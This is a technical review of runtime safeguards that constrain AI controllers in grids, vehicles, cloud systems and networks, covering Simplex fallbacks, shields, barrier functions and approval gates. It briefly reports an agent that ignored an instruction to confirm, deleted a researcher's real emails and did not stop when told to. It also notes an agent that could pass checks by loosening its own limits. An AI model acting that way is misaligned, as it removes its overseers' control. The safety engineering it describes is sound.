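# Design patterns for constraining autonomous AI in power grids, vehicles, computing and networks

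## The problem these designs solve and the four fields that use them

Runtime safeguards are parts that engineers add to an automated system to keep its actions within limits while it runs. Engineers have used them for decades in aircraft and industrial plants. They now matter more because a learned model often makes the decisions, such as a neural network that steers a car or a large language model that turns an operator's request into new settings for a mobile network. To constrain such a model, called the AI controller, engineers add filters on its commands, monitors that raise alarms, simpler controllers that can take over, steps that require a person's approval, and ways to undo damage. The same designs recur in power grids, vehicles, computing and communication networks.

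Engineers surround the AI controller with safeguards because they cannot fully verify it. An engineer can state exactly what a thermostat should do and check every case, but a large model has too many possible behaviours to check. For an open-ended task such as reading a street scene, there is often no exact statement of correct behaviour to check against. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) identifies both obstacles. It adds that even if a model scores well on benchmarks, the system built around it can exceed its limits when conditions change, because information can disappear or change meaning on its way from sensors through perception to planning. The paper recommends that engineers stop treating the model as the trusted core and concentrate proof on the parts around it.

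The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which began in industrial process control. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates its origin to about twenty years earlier. A capable but unverified controller runs the system most of the time, a monitor watches for approaching danger, and a switch can hand control to a simple, verified backup. If the monitor always reacts while recovery is still possible, the switch always works, and the backup always recovers when it takes over in time, then the system stays within its limits whatever the unverified controller commands. This holds however that controller works. It could be a neural network, complex control software or even a human pilot, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the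 ground, the backup is one preset manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

Engineers have to establish each "always" in that argument, and each depends on accurate sensor readings and an accurate model of the physical system. They disagree about how much to prove in advance. Some demand extensive proof for the backup, the monitor and the switch, while others assume nothing about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. In its case study of groups of F-16 aircraft, the architecture prevented collisions even though the neural-network controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. A second copy of the AI controller would be a cheaper backup, but it would have the same design faults, which is the reason *Synergistic Simplex*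 (2026) gives for pairing components that work in different ways.

### Where each safeguard sits in the control loop

An AI controller works in a loop. It observes the system, decides on an action, acts, and then observes the result. Three stages (observe, decide and act) are enough to show where the safeguards go, but researchers sometimes use more. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into five stages and attaches a type of control to each, with logging across all of them.

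Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, gives the example of an AI agent that manages the electric power systems of a fleet of autonomous service vehicles. The designer limits the agent's authority in advance. It may read telemetry and run simulations, but it may send only reversible commands with capped values. When one vehicle sends an overheating alert, the agent guesses that fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells and proposes lowering the vehicle's power. Before the command is sent, other components check it against the required format and the fleet's rules, then test it in a simulation. The command goes out only if it passes these checks and the predicted risk is within the configured limit. Otherwise, the vehicle receives no command and the case goes to a person.

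A safety filter passes safe commands and blocks or alters unsafe ones. It sits at the same point as those checks, between deciding and acting. An approval gate, which holds an action until a person approves it, sits there too. Monitors can watch any stage. A fallback controller takes over the deciding stage, and rollback returns the system to a recorded earlier state after the action.

Where a safeguard sits determines what it can catch. A filter just before the motors will stop a dangerous command from a malfunctioning planner, but if it reads the same spoofed GPS receiver as the planner, it will miss a command that looks sensible but is based on a false position.

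### How the four fields differ

A designer who wants to use a safeguard from one field in another needs to know how fast a bad action does harm, whether anyone can undo it, whether the system has a safe state (one it can stay in without causing harm), and how well equations can express the limits.

On power grids, AI mostly gives advice. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as a source of real-time recommendations for human operators. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding more tools of this kind. Utilities already use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. The grid's limits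 are unusually easy to write down, because voltages, the heat ratings of lines and the output of generators all enter equations that standard software solves. Other features of the grid make AI harder to constrain. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, put grid dispatch on a timescale of seconds. Reversing a switching command does not undo a blackout it has already caused. The grid also has no simple safe state, because turning it off causes the harm that the limits are meant to prevent.

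In cars and drones, a learned planner picks a path and the motors carry it out. There is much less time to respond, only milliseconds, and a collision can't be undone. Many vehicles have a safe state. A car can park off the road and a drone can often land, but a fast jet near the ground has only safer and less safe manoeuvres. Equations describe speed, braking distance and separation well but the contents of a street scene badly, so a filter can keep a car two metres from a cyclist only after a perception system, usually a learned one, has detected the cyclist.

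Of the four fields, cluster and cloud management tolerates errors best. Operators can often pause a large computing job or restart it from a saved copy, and a recovery can take hours without harming anyone. Deleting a database that has no backup is an exception. *SOL* (2022) presents a framework for learning agents that run on individual cloud servers and can improve resource use. Quotas and temperature limits are easy to write as equations, but whether a change to a cloud system exposes customers' data depends on what the change means. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) has several AI reviewers judge a proposed change before it runs, and describes the resulting assurance as probabilistic.

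Communication networks typically use AI to turn an "intent", an operator's plain statement of what the network should achieve, into configuration. *IntAgent* (Soliman, Refaey and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent for mobile core networks that predicts traffic and schedules policies on request. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) describes related systems that check measurements from the running network against the original intent. A bad configuration takes effect as soon as the devices load it. Operators can restore the last working one, which serves as a rough safe state, if they can still reach the devices. Equations can express link capacities and forbidden routes, but not what the operator meant. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in network control loops, cites work on validating intents for satellite routing.

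Google's AI system for data-centre cooling operates under several safeguards. It began in 2016 by recommending settings that people then applied, and by 2018 it controlled the cooling directly. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes this change and lists safeguards that include continuous monitoring, two layers of checks on each action, automatic failover to a neutral state and the option for operators to exit AI control at any time.

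The table gives one example of each pattern in each field. The examples come from Al-Refai and colleagues unless a cell names another source.

| Pattern | Power grids | Vehicles and drones | Computing | Communication networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited authority | Language model for grid analysis that works offline with sandboxed tools | Fleet agent restricted to reversible, capped commands (Nowaczyk) | Learning agents that run outside customers' virtual machines (*SOL*) | |
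| Check before a command takes effect | Grid-Agent validates a proposed repair before accepting it | Control barrier functions, equations that restrict motion commands | AI reviewers certify a cloud change (*Semantic Quorum Assurance*) | Validated intents for satellite routing (*SoK*) |
| Monitor | | Detection of false GPS signals from a drone's camera video | Continuous check that AI cooling control keeps its limits (DeepMind) | Network measurements compared with the original intent (*LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks*) |
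| Fallback controller | | Black-Box Simplex (Mehmood and colleagues) | The site's ordinary cooling rules (DeepMind) | |
| Human approval or supervision | GAIA recommends; dispatchers decide | Fleet agent passes a case to a person when a check fails (Nowaczyk) | Operators can leave AI control at any time (DeepMind) | LUMI writes a request in an intermediate language that people can inspect |
| Rollback | Grid-Agent reverses a failed repair | | SagaLLM pairs each action with one that reverses it | |

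Such a system may exist even where a cell is empty. Vehicles have no rollback entry because motion leaves no earlier state to restore. The missing fallback entry for grids is consistent with Al-Refai and colleagues, who list fail-safe fallback policies among the things that future grid agents need. Grids have long had relays that automatically disconnect faulty equipment, but these protect the equipment and do not replace an AI controller's judgement.

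### What the Al-Refai survey found

The survey by Al-Refai and colleagues at Texas A&M University, which appeared in July 2026, is the broadest comparison of the four fields. They rated 44 works as giving strong, partial or weak support for each of five dimensions of trust: safety, robustness, transparency, accountability, and privacy and security. The ratings are the group's own judgement. The group states no search protocol or inclusion criteria, so the results describe a selection of works and cannot show how common anything is in the literature as a whole.

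Four patterns recur in these designs. In the first, a language model interprets and plans while a conventional, checkable component calculates or acts. GridMind, for instance, leaves power-flow calculations to an ordinary solver. The second splits one large agent into specialised roles, which keeps faults local and makes them easier to find. The third adds loops that detect errors and recover from them. The fourth limits the agent's autonomy, for example by keeping it advisory or by putting a filter between it and the motors.

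The failures these fields share are closely related to the patterns. The step from reasoning to action remains the weakest point because few researchers deliberately attack it to test it. One exception is INTENDER, a testing tool that showed attackers could target the way networks handle intents. Most evaluations use curated tasks, so there is little evidence about rare or hostile conditions. In a rare event, GAIA, the dispatch adviser, sometimes gave the right recommendation late or without enough urgency. Audit records cover parts of a decision, such as one tool call, but seldom the whole chain from request to consequence. Every tool, memory store and link between agents that makes a system more capable or better grounded also gives an attacker another way in.

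The survey reports that no applied system scored strongly on more than two or three of the five dimensions. In its table, the highest count is two, excluding frameworks built purely for evaluation. No applied system in computing or networks has a strong mark for safety. These results are less serious than they appear because the table mixes whole systems with components, standards and studies of attacks. For example, a control barrier function is a mathematical method for keeping a robot away from obstacles, and it gets a weak mark for auditability because it isn't designed to keep records. A designer would combine it with a logging system, but the survey does not rate such combinations.

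### Does common practice show that unrestricted autonomy fails?

Al-Refai and colleagues argue that bounded autonomy, the fourth pattern, arose "independently across four unrelated engineering communities". They take this as their strongest evidence that unrestricted autonomy is not yet viable in any critical infrastructure. That conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest.

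Engineers may have chosen limits because unrestricted systems fail, but regulation, liability, habit and the audit problem that Wilden describes would produce the same pattern of adoption. The survey can't separate these explanations because it neither compares similar systems with and without a given safeguard nor records unrestricted systems that people tried and abandoned. Its four fields were also chosen for their well-defined constraints and hard safety requirements, and engineers in such fields were always likely to enforce limits.

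It is also doubtful that the four fields reached these designs independently. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* borrows from vehicle and robot control, presenting its method for cloud changes as an analogue of Simplex and of shields, which are safety filters computed from a discrete model. Part of the survey's evidence on networks comes from general tests of tool-using agents, which Al-Refai and colleagues acknowledge are not network-management papers. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, offer some evidence for independence. They write that research on guardrails for language models grew up largely apart from robotics and often rediscovered its ideas. But their subject is language models in general, with applications in therapy and schools, and their own contribution is to import shielding from robotics.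 The four fields probably amount to more than one independent observation but fewer than four.

The survey's evidence is weakest for computing. Much of it concerns hardware faults: saved copies that let a calculation resume after a processor fails, a checksum method from 1984, and self-healing software from 2005. These techniques would be just as useful in a cluster without AI, and they are little help in deciding how much authority an AI controller should have. Google's cooling system is better evidence. It operated within limits throughout, which fits the survey's conclusion, but it also went from giving advice to controlling the cooling directly within two years.

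That case also shows how broad the term "bounded" is, since it applies both to GAIA, which cannot act at all, and to a system that runs a data centre's cooling by itself under supervision. If any safeguard counts as a bound, then almost every engineered system is bounded and the claim tells a designer very little. The survey does support the narrower claim that someone who wants to remove a particular safeguard will find few precedents in these fields and would need to measure what that safeguard had been preventing.

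## Deciding what the AI may do and writing down its limits

A safety filter or monitor can enforce only limits that somebody has written down. Engineers first list the harms the system could cause and turn each one into a limit that a machine can check. They then state the conditions under which those limits hold and decide how much the AI controller may do without a person.

The list of harms has to include those that occur when nothing breaks. Al-Refai and colleagues point to ISO 21448, a road vehicle safety standard that covers hazards arising when a working part is not good enough for its task or the specification has a gap. For example, a camera can work exactly as designed and still fail to pick out a grey lorry in fog, and a list of component failures alone would omit the resulting collision.

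A harm such as "damage to customers' equipment" is too vague for a machine to check, so engineers look for a measurable quantity to use instead. *X-GridAgent* (Wen and Chen, 2025) gives an example for voltage. The operating guide for the Texas grid sets a normal range of 131.1 to 144.9 kilovolts for equipment rated at 138 kilovolts. Dividing by 138 gives 0.95 to 1.05, the form grid software uses, and the software can compare the voltage at every point on the grid with those two numbers.

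A more demanding grid limit, called the N-1 criterion, is that after the loss of any one line, no remaining line may carry more than its rated load. Software checks this by deleting each line in turn from a model of the grid and recalculating the flows. In a computing cluster, a checkable limit is that the servers on one circuit never draw more power than the circuit's rating. In a network, it might be that no traffic from the guest Wi-Fi can reach the server that holds student records. Verification tools can check rules of this kind in less than a second, according to *Hey, Lumi! Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Network Management* (Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues, 2021).

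### Why obeying every limit now is not enough

The constraint set contains the states that break no limit at this moment. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* expresses each limit as a function of the system's state, and the function's value must not fall below zero. For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, the function is their separation in metres minus 30. For a car approaching a fixed obstacle, it is the distance to the obstacle.

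The safe set is smaller than the constraint set because it contains only the states from which a controller can keep the system within its limits for all future time. A car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 m/s with 6 m/s² of braking, that is 400/12, or 33.3 metres. A car 25 metres from an obstacle has not hit it, so the car is in the constraint set, but even with full braking from that moment it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s. A filter that checks only the constraint set would not intervene before the crash.

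The safe set depends on the controller as well as the car. If the backup controller brakes at only 3 m/s², the car needs 66.7 metres to stop. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any permitted controller could achieve, and a practical backup controller usually achieves a smaller one.

Real systems also need time to react. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) adds the distance covered before the brakes act and a fixed margin to the braking distance. Its example is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a braking deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres. The robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres, and braking accounts for less than half of that. The same delay would add 5 metres for the car.

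The N-1 criterion applies some of this foresight to the grid. It rules out any state in which losing one line would overload another, even if every line is currently within its rating. It covers only a single failure, though, so it is a rough substitute for a safe set.

### Stating the operating conditions

The 6 m/s² figure assumes a dry road. On ice, where braking might slow the car at only 1 m/s², the same car needs 200 metres to stop, and a filter that still uses 33.3 metres will let it crash. So the designer has to record the conditions for which the limits were calculated, such as road surface, weather and top speed. In driving, engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Under ISO 21448, as Al-Refai and colleagues describe it, the designer should define this domain, detect when the vehicle has left it, and then trigger a safe fallback.

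Software that only analyses a system also has operating conditions. X-GridAgent calculates how power flows once a grid has settled. Wen and Chen leave the rapid changes just after a fault to future work. An engineer who asks the tool whether the grid would survive those first seconds is using it outside its operating conditions, even if the grid is behaving normally.

### How much authority to grant

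An AI controller can advise a person, act after a person approves, or act alone. A designer can set the level of autonomy for each action, as in Nowaczyk's fleet agent, which has more freedom to read data than to send commands. The level should depend on how much harm a wrong action could do before somebody notices and reverses it.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary official guidance on what AI should be allowed to do in computer systems that control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote it with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of six other countries. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment, because they can produce false information and may be too unreliable. They also advise operators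 to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop.

If the AI only makes recommendations, the agencies say operators can put these through their existing process for approving changes. If it acts on equipment directly, the agencies urge caution because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They suggest safety thresholds, independent sensors and points at which a person can intervene. They also want operators to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant returns to conventional automation. They do not oppose all use of AI in equipment, and note that some modern industrial controllers already run small predictive models, while language models typically run on business networks.

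This guidance is clear about language models and safety decisions but vague about everything else. The agencies advise limiting active control without forbidding it, and they do not say how much is too much. Their definition of the equipment concerned includes building management, so it covers Google's cooling system. People supervise that system and can take over, but nobody approves each action. An operator could reasonably read the guidance as either allowing or discouraging this arrangement.

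ERCOT describes machine learning in an advisory role. The American Public Power Association reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. The paper describes a surge of new products and the growing complexity of the grid.

### Narrowing what the model can output

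A designer can also limit an AI controller's authority by restricting what it can output. A model that writes free-form commands can do anything the command language allows. If it can only choose a function from a short list and fill in the arguments, the designer can inspect the whole list in advance.

In GridMind, a system from Argonne National Laboratory, an engineer asks a question in plain language, the language model chooses a study, and a conventional solver does the calculation. The model has seven functions, which solve a test grid, change a load, simulate the loss of a line, or report results. None of them operates real equipment. Jin, Kim and Kwon (*GridMind*, 2025) ran the system with six language models on standard test grids of 14 to 300 buses (connection points). On the 118-bus grid, all six models found the cheapest safe output for each generator every time.

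The results varied more when the language model had more to decide. Jin and colleagues asked for the five lines whose loss would do the most damage. Five models named the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini replaced one of those lines with another and reported 165%. There was no reference answer, so the test cannot show whether five models overlooked a worse case or one made a mistake. Even with an accurate solver, the lines reported to the engineer depended on the language model.

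A solver also does not guarantee a sound answer. Jin and colleagues describe a check that rejects any solution in which supply and demand do not balance almost exactly. Yet a log in their paper marks the 118-bus grid as solved with no limits broken, although it shows 4,242 MW of load and only 3,868 MW of generation. The language model flagged the gap as a possible reporting error. The same log puts the most heavily loaded line at 4% of its limit, which is hard to reconcile with a 137% overload after the loss of one line. The two studies may have used different line ratings, and a limit on line loading is reliable only if the rating is accurate. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) warns that these standard grids exist in several versions, some significantly different, and it could not determine which versions Grid-Agent and GAIA used.

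X-GridAgent has a wider range of functions, grouped into eight servers. Wen and Chen ran 11 queries 30 times each, on grids up to a synthetic 2,000-bus model of Texas, and report a 100% success rate against answers they had calculated by conventional methods. In one query, the tool removed a line from the 118-bus grid and found that the voltage at one bus would fall to 0.929, below the limit of 0.94. Another query was for the cheapest dispatch with every load doubled. The solver found no solution, and the tool reported this instead of inventing a cost.

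Eleven queries are a small sample, and Wen and Chen chose them. A related tool with a similar name, *Grid-Mind* (2026), assesses the impact of connecting new equipment to a grid. It also leaves quantitative decisions to solvers, and it passed 49 of 56 test scenarios. X-GridAgent also relies on the language model itself to judge whether a task is complete. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) rates X-GridAgent's verification as "implicit" and contrasts it with the explicit check in the paper's own agent, so the rating is not neutral. The paper's table also lists PowerGraph-LLM, in which the language model predicts the result without a solver, so nothing in the design distinguishes a calculated number from a plausible one.

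LUMI applies the same principle to campus networks. When an operator types a request such as "Inspect traffic for the dorm", a neural network picks out the action and the target. LUMI assembles these into a statement in Nile, a restricted language that reads almost like English, and asks the operator whether it is right. Conventional software turns the statement into device settings only after the operator confirms it. Nile has a fixed set of operations, such as allowing, blocking or rate-limiting traffic, and every statement must name its target or its origin and destination. Even when the neural network makes a mistake, it can only produce commands that Nile can express.

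Jacobs and colleagues tested the translation on 200 requests, a quarter of them based on the published policies of 50 US campuses. 99.2% of LUMI's labels were correct, and it found 96.9% of the items it should have. On an emulated campus network of about 180 devices, most types of request took about a tenth of a second to deploy. In a trial, 26 users confirmed 89.5% of the translations at once and corrected another 5.7% through feedback. The remaining 4.8% stayed wrong. LUMI had particular trouble with times such as "from 4pm to 7pm".

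These figures measure whether LUMI interpreted the words correctly. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations* (2025) objects that LUMI extracts phrases such as "exam areas" but does not do the core reasoning. Newer designs use the language model for more of that reasoning but keep the restricted format. In *Agentic AI for Intent Management and Control in Autonomous Communication Networks* (2026), a language model sorts each request for a radio network into separate blocks for objectives, constraints and requirements. Another block records who made the request, its priority and how long it remains valid. This separation should make it easier for ordinary software to check the constraints without interpreting the whole request.

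### Least privilege, and why a prompt is not a limit

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs. An AI system that predicts when a generator will require maintenance needs to read sensor data but doesn't need to send the generator commands. CISA and its partners therefore recommend that the plant push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection back in. They also recommend that the AI appear in logs under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines.

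The limits should be stored where the AI controller can read them but not change them. One of X-GridAgent's servers can change a grid's voltage limits, and in the Texas example the agent looked up the official range and applied it to a test grid. This is useful in a simulation, but in a live system an AI controller with that access could pass every check by loosening the limits, either by mistake or because an attacker had misled it.

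Designers sometimes try to withhold authority from a model by telling it what not to do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a case in which this failed. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

An instruction in a prompt makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, but if the model produces a delete command anyway, the mail server will carry it out. An enforced limit works outside the model. The researcher could have given the agent an account that could not delete mail, or placed a program between the agent and the mail server to hold every deletion until she approved it. Either limit would have prevented the deletions even if the model ignored her instruction. GridMind's prompt tells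 the model never to invent a solver's results, and separate code checks the format of the data, which still works when the model disregards the prompt.

### How written limits fail

The list of harms may miss one. In part of Yan's study, participants set rules for four kinds of action by a simulated assistant: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five of the assistant's 18 actions fitted none of these categories, so they ran automatically. They did no harm in the experiment, since every action that exceeded the user's request fell into one of the four categories. But a dangerous action outside the categories would also have run automatically. Yan's working software is safer because it asks the user by default whenever no rule applies. That default is harder to use in a vehicle or on a grid, where holding an unfamiliar command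 for approval can cause harm.

Ambiguous requests cause a different kind of failure, in which a request can be reasonable alone but harmful in combination with another. Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trust for Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Networking*, describe a network that sends dormitory traffic through an inspection device. An operator then asks it to block UDP traffic for the servers. The two routes overlap, so the new rule also blocks UDP traffic for the dormitory, which nobody requested. This could happen even if the operator confirmed that the request was translated correctly.

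To catch such conflicts, the group added a detector that compares each new request with those already in force. They found nine conflicts among 213 pairs of real policies, each pair from a single university. On these pairs, the detector scored 0.947 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. With only nine conflicts to find, a few errors would change that score considerably, and the detector scored only about 0.8 on a larger set of 1,221 pairs. People may also not agree on what counts as a conflict. In the group's 2021 paper, an earlier classifier flagged nine of 213 pairs, but the group judged most of them harmless, such as a weekly allowance of 10 GB alongside a daily one of 5 GB.

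A limit can also fail because it measures a proxy for the harm. Yan's software determines whether a tool can delete or spend from the tool's name, description and input format, without observing what the tool does. On 100 previously unseen tools, its classification of the main type of action matched that of human reviewers 90% of the time, but the reviewers had read the same descriptions. If a description omits that a tool deletes files, both the software and the reviewers will misclassify the tool, and a rule against deletion will not stop it.

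Physical limits have the same weakness. In an example from Or, who heads a company that works on authorising robot actions, the warehouse robot relies on an old map. The robot needs 0.95 metres to stop. A pallet now stands in the aisle, but the map shows open floor, so the proposed movement passes the check and the robot drives into the pallet. The formula was right, but it used the distance to the nearest obstacle on the map instead of the nearest obstacle in the aisle. To prevent this, Or proposes subtracting the uncertainty in the measured clearance before comparing it with the stopping distance. That works only if the system can estimate how far out of date its map might be.

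## Correcting unsafe commands with a mathematical model

A written limit describes states that the system must avoid, but an AI controller issues commands, so a safety filter uses a mathematical model of the system to predict whether each command would lead to one of those states. If the system has a manageable number of distinct states, engineers can compute the safe commands for each one in advance. If it moves continuously, as a car does, they can write an inequality that every command must satisfy.

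### Shields

Researchers first proposed shields, the filters computed from a discrete model, for conventional systems that react to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The paper's example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The program opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Each second, 0 to 1 litres flow out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open.

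To build the shield, the designer first describes the system as states and actions. In the tank example, a state records the water level and how recently the valve changed, and the actions are "open" and "close". Combining the rules with the model of the tank gives 602 states. A computer marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state under the worst flows the model permits. It repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states are the safe set. While the system runs, the shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are in that set.

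The finished shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could fill the tank. It keeps the valve open when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the learning program cannot break a rule as long as the tank behaves as the model permits. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Neither proof depends on how the learning program works.

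A shield can give the AI a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check the choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. Checking afterwards works even with an AI controller that nobody can retrain, and the controller needs no information about the shield. If the AI ranks several actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one, which disrupts the AI's plans less than an arbitrary replacement.

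Whether the shield acts before or after the program chooses an action also affects learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) notes that shielding before the choice requires a learning algorithm that can accept a restricted list of actions. Shielding afterwards works with any algorithm but can bias what it learns, because the program proposes one action and sees the result of another. Alshiekh and colleagues considered punishing the program for an unsafe proposal, or crediting the proposal with the reward the replacement earned. With either method, the trained program may still propose unsafe actions, so the operator must leave the shield on after training.

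### Shields that accept some risk

A strict shield blocks any action that could ever lead to a violation, however unlikely. On an icy surface, that might rule out every useful move. A probabilistic shield instead calculates the risk of each action and compares it with a threshold. The risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and R(s′) is the lowest probability of an eventual violation that the best later choices could achieve. Suppose a step has a 10% chance of sliding a robot onto a tile from which it has at least a 20% chance of falling, and is otherwise harmless. The risk is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. A shield with a 5% threshold would permit the step, and one with a 1% threshold would block it. If every action exceeds the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits only the least risky.

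They tested such shields in MiniGridSafe, a set of simulated grid worlds. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. They trained agents with a shield threshold of 1%, with a threshold of 0.1%, and without a shield, five times each. Both shields kept falls rare, and the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agents learned to reach the goal reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training. In another world, a shield that assumed the worst possible moves by a patrolling opponent let the agent reach its goal persistently. Without the shield, the agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively.

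The experiments test the shield under favourable conditions. The software generates the shield's model from the same definition as the simulated world, so the two match exactly and the experiments do not test the effect of modelling errors. The software also has to list every state individually, which restricts it to small problems.

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If a shield permits every action with a risk of up to 5%, an agent can take 20 independent 5% risks, which gives it a 64% chance of at least one violation. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that limit the total risk, and proves that no such shield can always be both safe and as permissive as a strict shield is when no risk is allowed. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with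 known probabilities.

The proof uses a small example. The system enters one of two branches with equal probability, and each branch offers a harmless action and a fatal one. If the total risk may be at most 50%, an AI that would choose the fatal action on only one branch is acceptable, but one that would choose it on both is not. The shield observes only the branch that occurred, so permitting the fatal action there may permit the unacceptable AI, while blocking it may interfere with the acceptable one.

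The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring more information from the AI. It keeps a budget for the remaining risk, and with each action the AI must also specify how to divide that budget among the possible outcomes. In the two-branch example, the AI could assign 100% to one branch and 0% to the other, for an average of 50%. This division shows which branch may contain the fatal action, so the shield can permit every acceptable plan.

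Heck and colleagues propose a shield that needs no such declaration. It starts by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through recorded decisions one at a time. It adds a decision to the permitted set only if the worst behaviour the enlarged set would allow stays within the total risk limit. The order matters because an early addition can leave too little of that limit for a more useful decision later.

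These shields were tested in simulation on four tasks, with three kinds of agent and three risk limits. The table shows results for agents trained only for reward. For each shield, it gives the share of actions allowed, followed by the probability of failure. The per-action shield lets each action add a limited amount of risk.

| Task | Failure without a shield | Total risk limit | Strict shield | Per-action shield | Shield built from records |
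|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 10% | 2.0%; 0% | 2.0%; 0% | 20.2%; 10.0% |
| Serving requests on battery power | 47.9% | 5% | 77.1%; 0% | 100%; 47.9% | 84.8%; 5.0% |
| Drone delivery, smaller model | 24.0% | 20% | 20.7%; 0% | 100%; 24.0% | 65.6%; 20.0% |
| Drone delivery, larger model | 91.2% | 20% | 16.0%; 0% | 91.5%; 13.9% | 74.3%; 20.0% |

The shield built from records stayed within every limit and always allowed more than the strict shield. The per-action shield was unpredictable. It blocked almost everything in the corridor and nothing in the battery task, yet on the larger drone model it was both safer and more permissive than the new shield. A designer using it would have to check the total risk for each application. The new shield that updates itself during use was slower than the strict shield, handling about 700 to 1,800 decisions a second compared with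 2,200 to 2,900. Even 700 a second is fast enough for many control loops, but these speeds were measured on models with at most about 87,000 states.

### Control barrier functions

Listing every state soon becomes impossible for a moving machine, since ten measurements with 100 levels each would give 10²⁰ combinations. A control barrier function replaces the list with a formula, usually written h, that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast h may fall.

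For a car approaching a fixed obstacle, h can be the distance left over after full braking:

h = d − v²/(2b),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the strongest braking available. If the AI commands an acceleration u, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − vu/b.

The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The car may use up its spare distance quickly when it has plenty but only slowly when it has little. At h = 0 it may not lose any more. Substituting dh/dt and solving for u gives the limit on the command:

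u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

The car from the earlier braking example, with v = 20 m/s and b = 6 m/s², needs 33.3 metres to stop. If it is 50 metres from the obstacle, h is 16.7 metres. With α = 0.5 per second, u must be at most −3.5 m/s², so the car must brake at 3.5 m/s² or harder. With α = 2 per second, the limit is +4 m/s², so the car may still accelerate. Both settings keep the car from hitting the obstacle if the model is exact, but the higher α lets the AI act uncorrected for longer and then requires harder braking.

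The filter sends the allowed command nearest to the one the AI requested. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes this as a filter's second objective, after safety. If the AI requests an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter with α = 0.5 changes it to braking at 3.5 m/s², and the filter with α = 2 passes it unchanged. Both filters pass a request to brake at 5 m/s². When the AI controls steering as well as acceleration, the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the allowed combination closest to the request.

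The choice of h matters as much as the choice of α. If h were the distance d, its rate of change would be −v, and u would not appear in the inequality. The filter could then detect that the car was approaching too fast but could not calculate how hard to brake.

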